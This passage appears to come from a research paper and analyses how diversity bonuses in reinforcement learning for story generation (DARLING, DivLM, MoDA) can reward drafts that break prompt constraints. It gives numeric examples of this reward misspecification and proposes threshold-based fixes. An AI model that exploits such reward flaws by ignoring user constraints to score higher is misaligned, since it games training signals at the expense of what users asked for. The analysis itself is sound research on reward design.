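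Constraints make compliant stories more alike, so a draft can easily differ from the rest by breaking one. Suppose a prompt requires the dragon to forgive the hunter. The dragon does so in seven of eight drafts, which the classifier treats as equivalent, and eats the hunter in the eighth. The reward model gives each compliant draft 8 and the other one 4. DARLING multiplies each score by the fraction of the other drafts that differ from it, so each compliant draft gets $8\times1/7=1.14$ and the non-compliant one gets $4\times1=4$. The average is 1.5, so training reinforces only the draft that broke the constraint, even though its quality score was half that of the others.

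A general quality score may not drop when an answer breaks a constraint. Lanchantin and colleagues found that their reward model did not penalize answers that broke the five-word limit, so they set those scores to zero when they evaluated the models. MoDA's threshold uses a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. Wen and colleagues tested a model from that family, and it often failed to pick the answer that met the constraints.

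DivLM checks whether a story follows the prompt, but a story can fail that check and still get the diversity bonus by passing the other two. If its bonus is 0.9, its total reward is $0.67+0.9=1.57$, while a story that passes all three checks with a bonus of 0.5 gets only 1.5. The bonus can also conflict with what a writer asks for. If the prompt says the hero is called Ruth, every compliant story loses part of its bonus for sharing that name. If the prompt asks for realistic fiction, as half of CS4's prompts do, a fantasy story can earn a larger bonus because it adds variety of genre.

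Pan and colleagues saw a related problem in mathematics. Rewarding entropy on all answers made the model too random, and its reward dropped sharply. Rewarding entropy only on correct answers made training much more stable. The equivalent for stories would be to give the bonus only to those that meet the constraints, much as RLMR checks constraints before comparing writing quality.

With a long list of constraints, though, such a strict check would leave almost no drafts to compare. Partial credit avoids this problem but shrinks the penalty for each violation. If the reward is the share of constraints met plus a diversity bonus of up to 1, breaking one constraint lowers the reward by 0.14 when there are seven constraints and by 0.026 when there are 39. As the list grows, a smaller gain in diversity is enough to offset a violation.

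One compromise would be to give the bonus only to drafts that meet at least as many constraints as the original model usually does, and to raise that threshold as the model improves. The bonus could also count only differences in details the prompt leaves open, which would exclude fixed details such as Ruth's name. DivPO would need the least change, because researchers could choose the most unusual story among those tied for the most constraints met. With 39 constraints, however, that group might often contain only one story, leaving no variety to select for.
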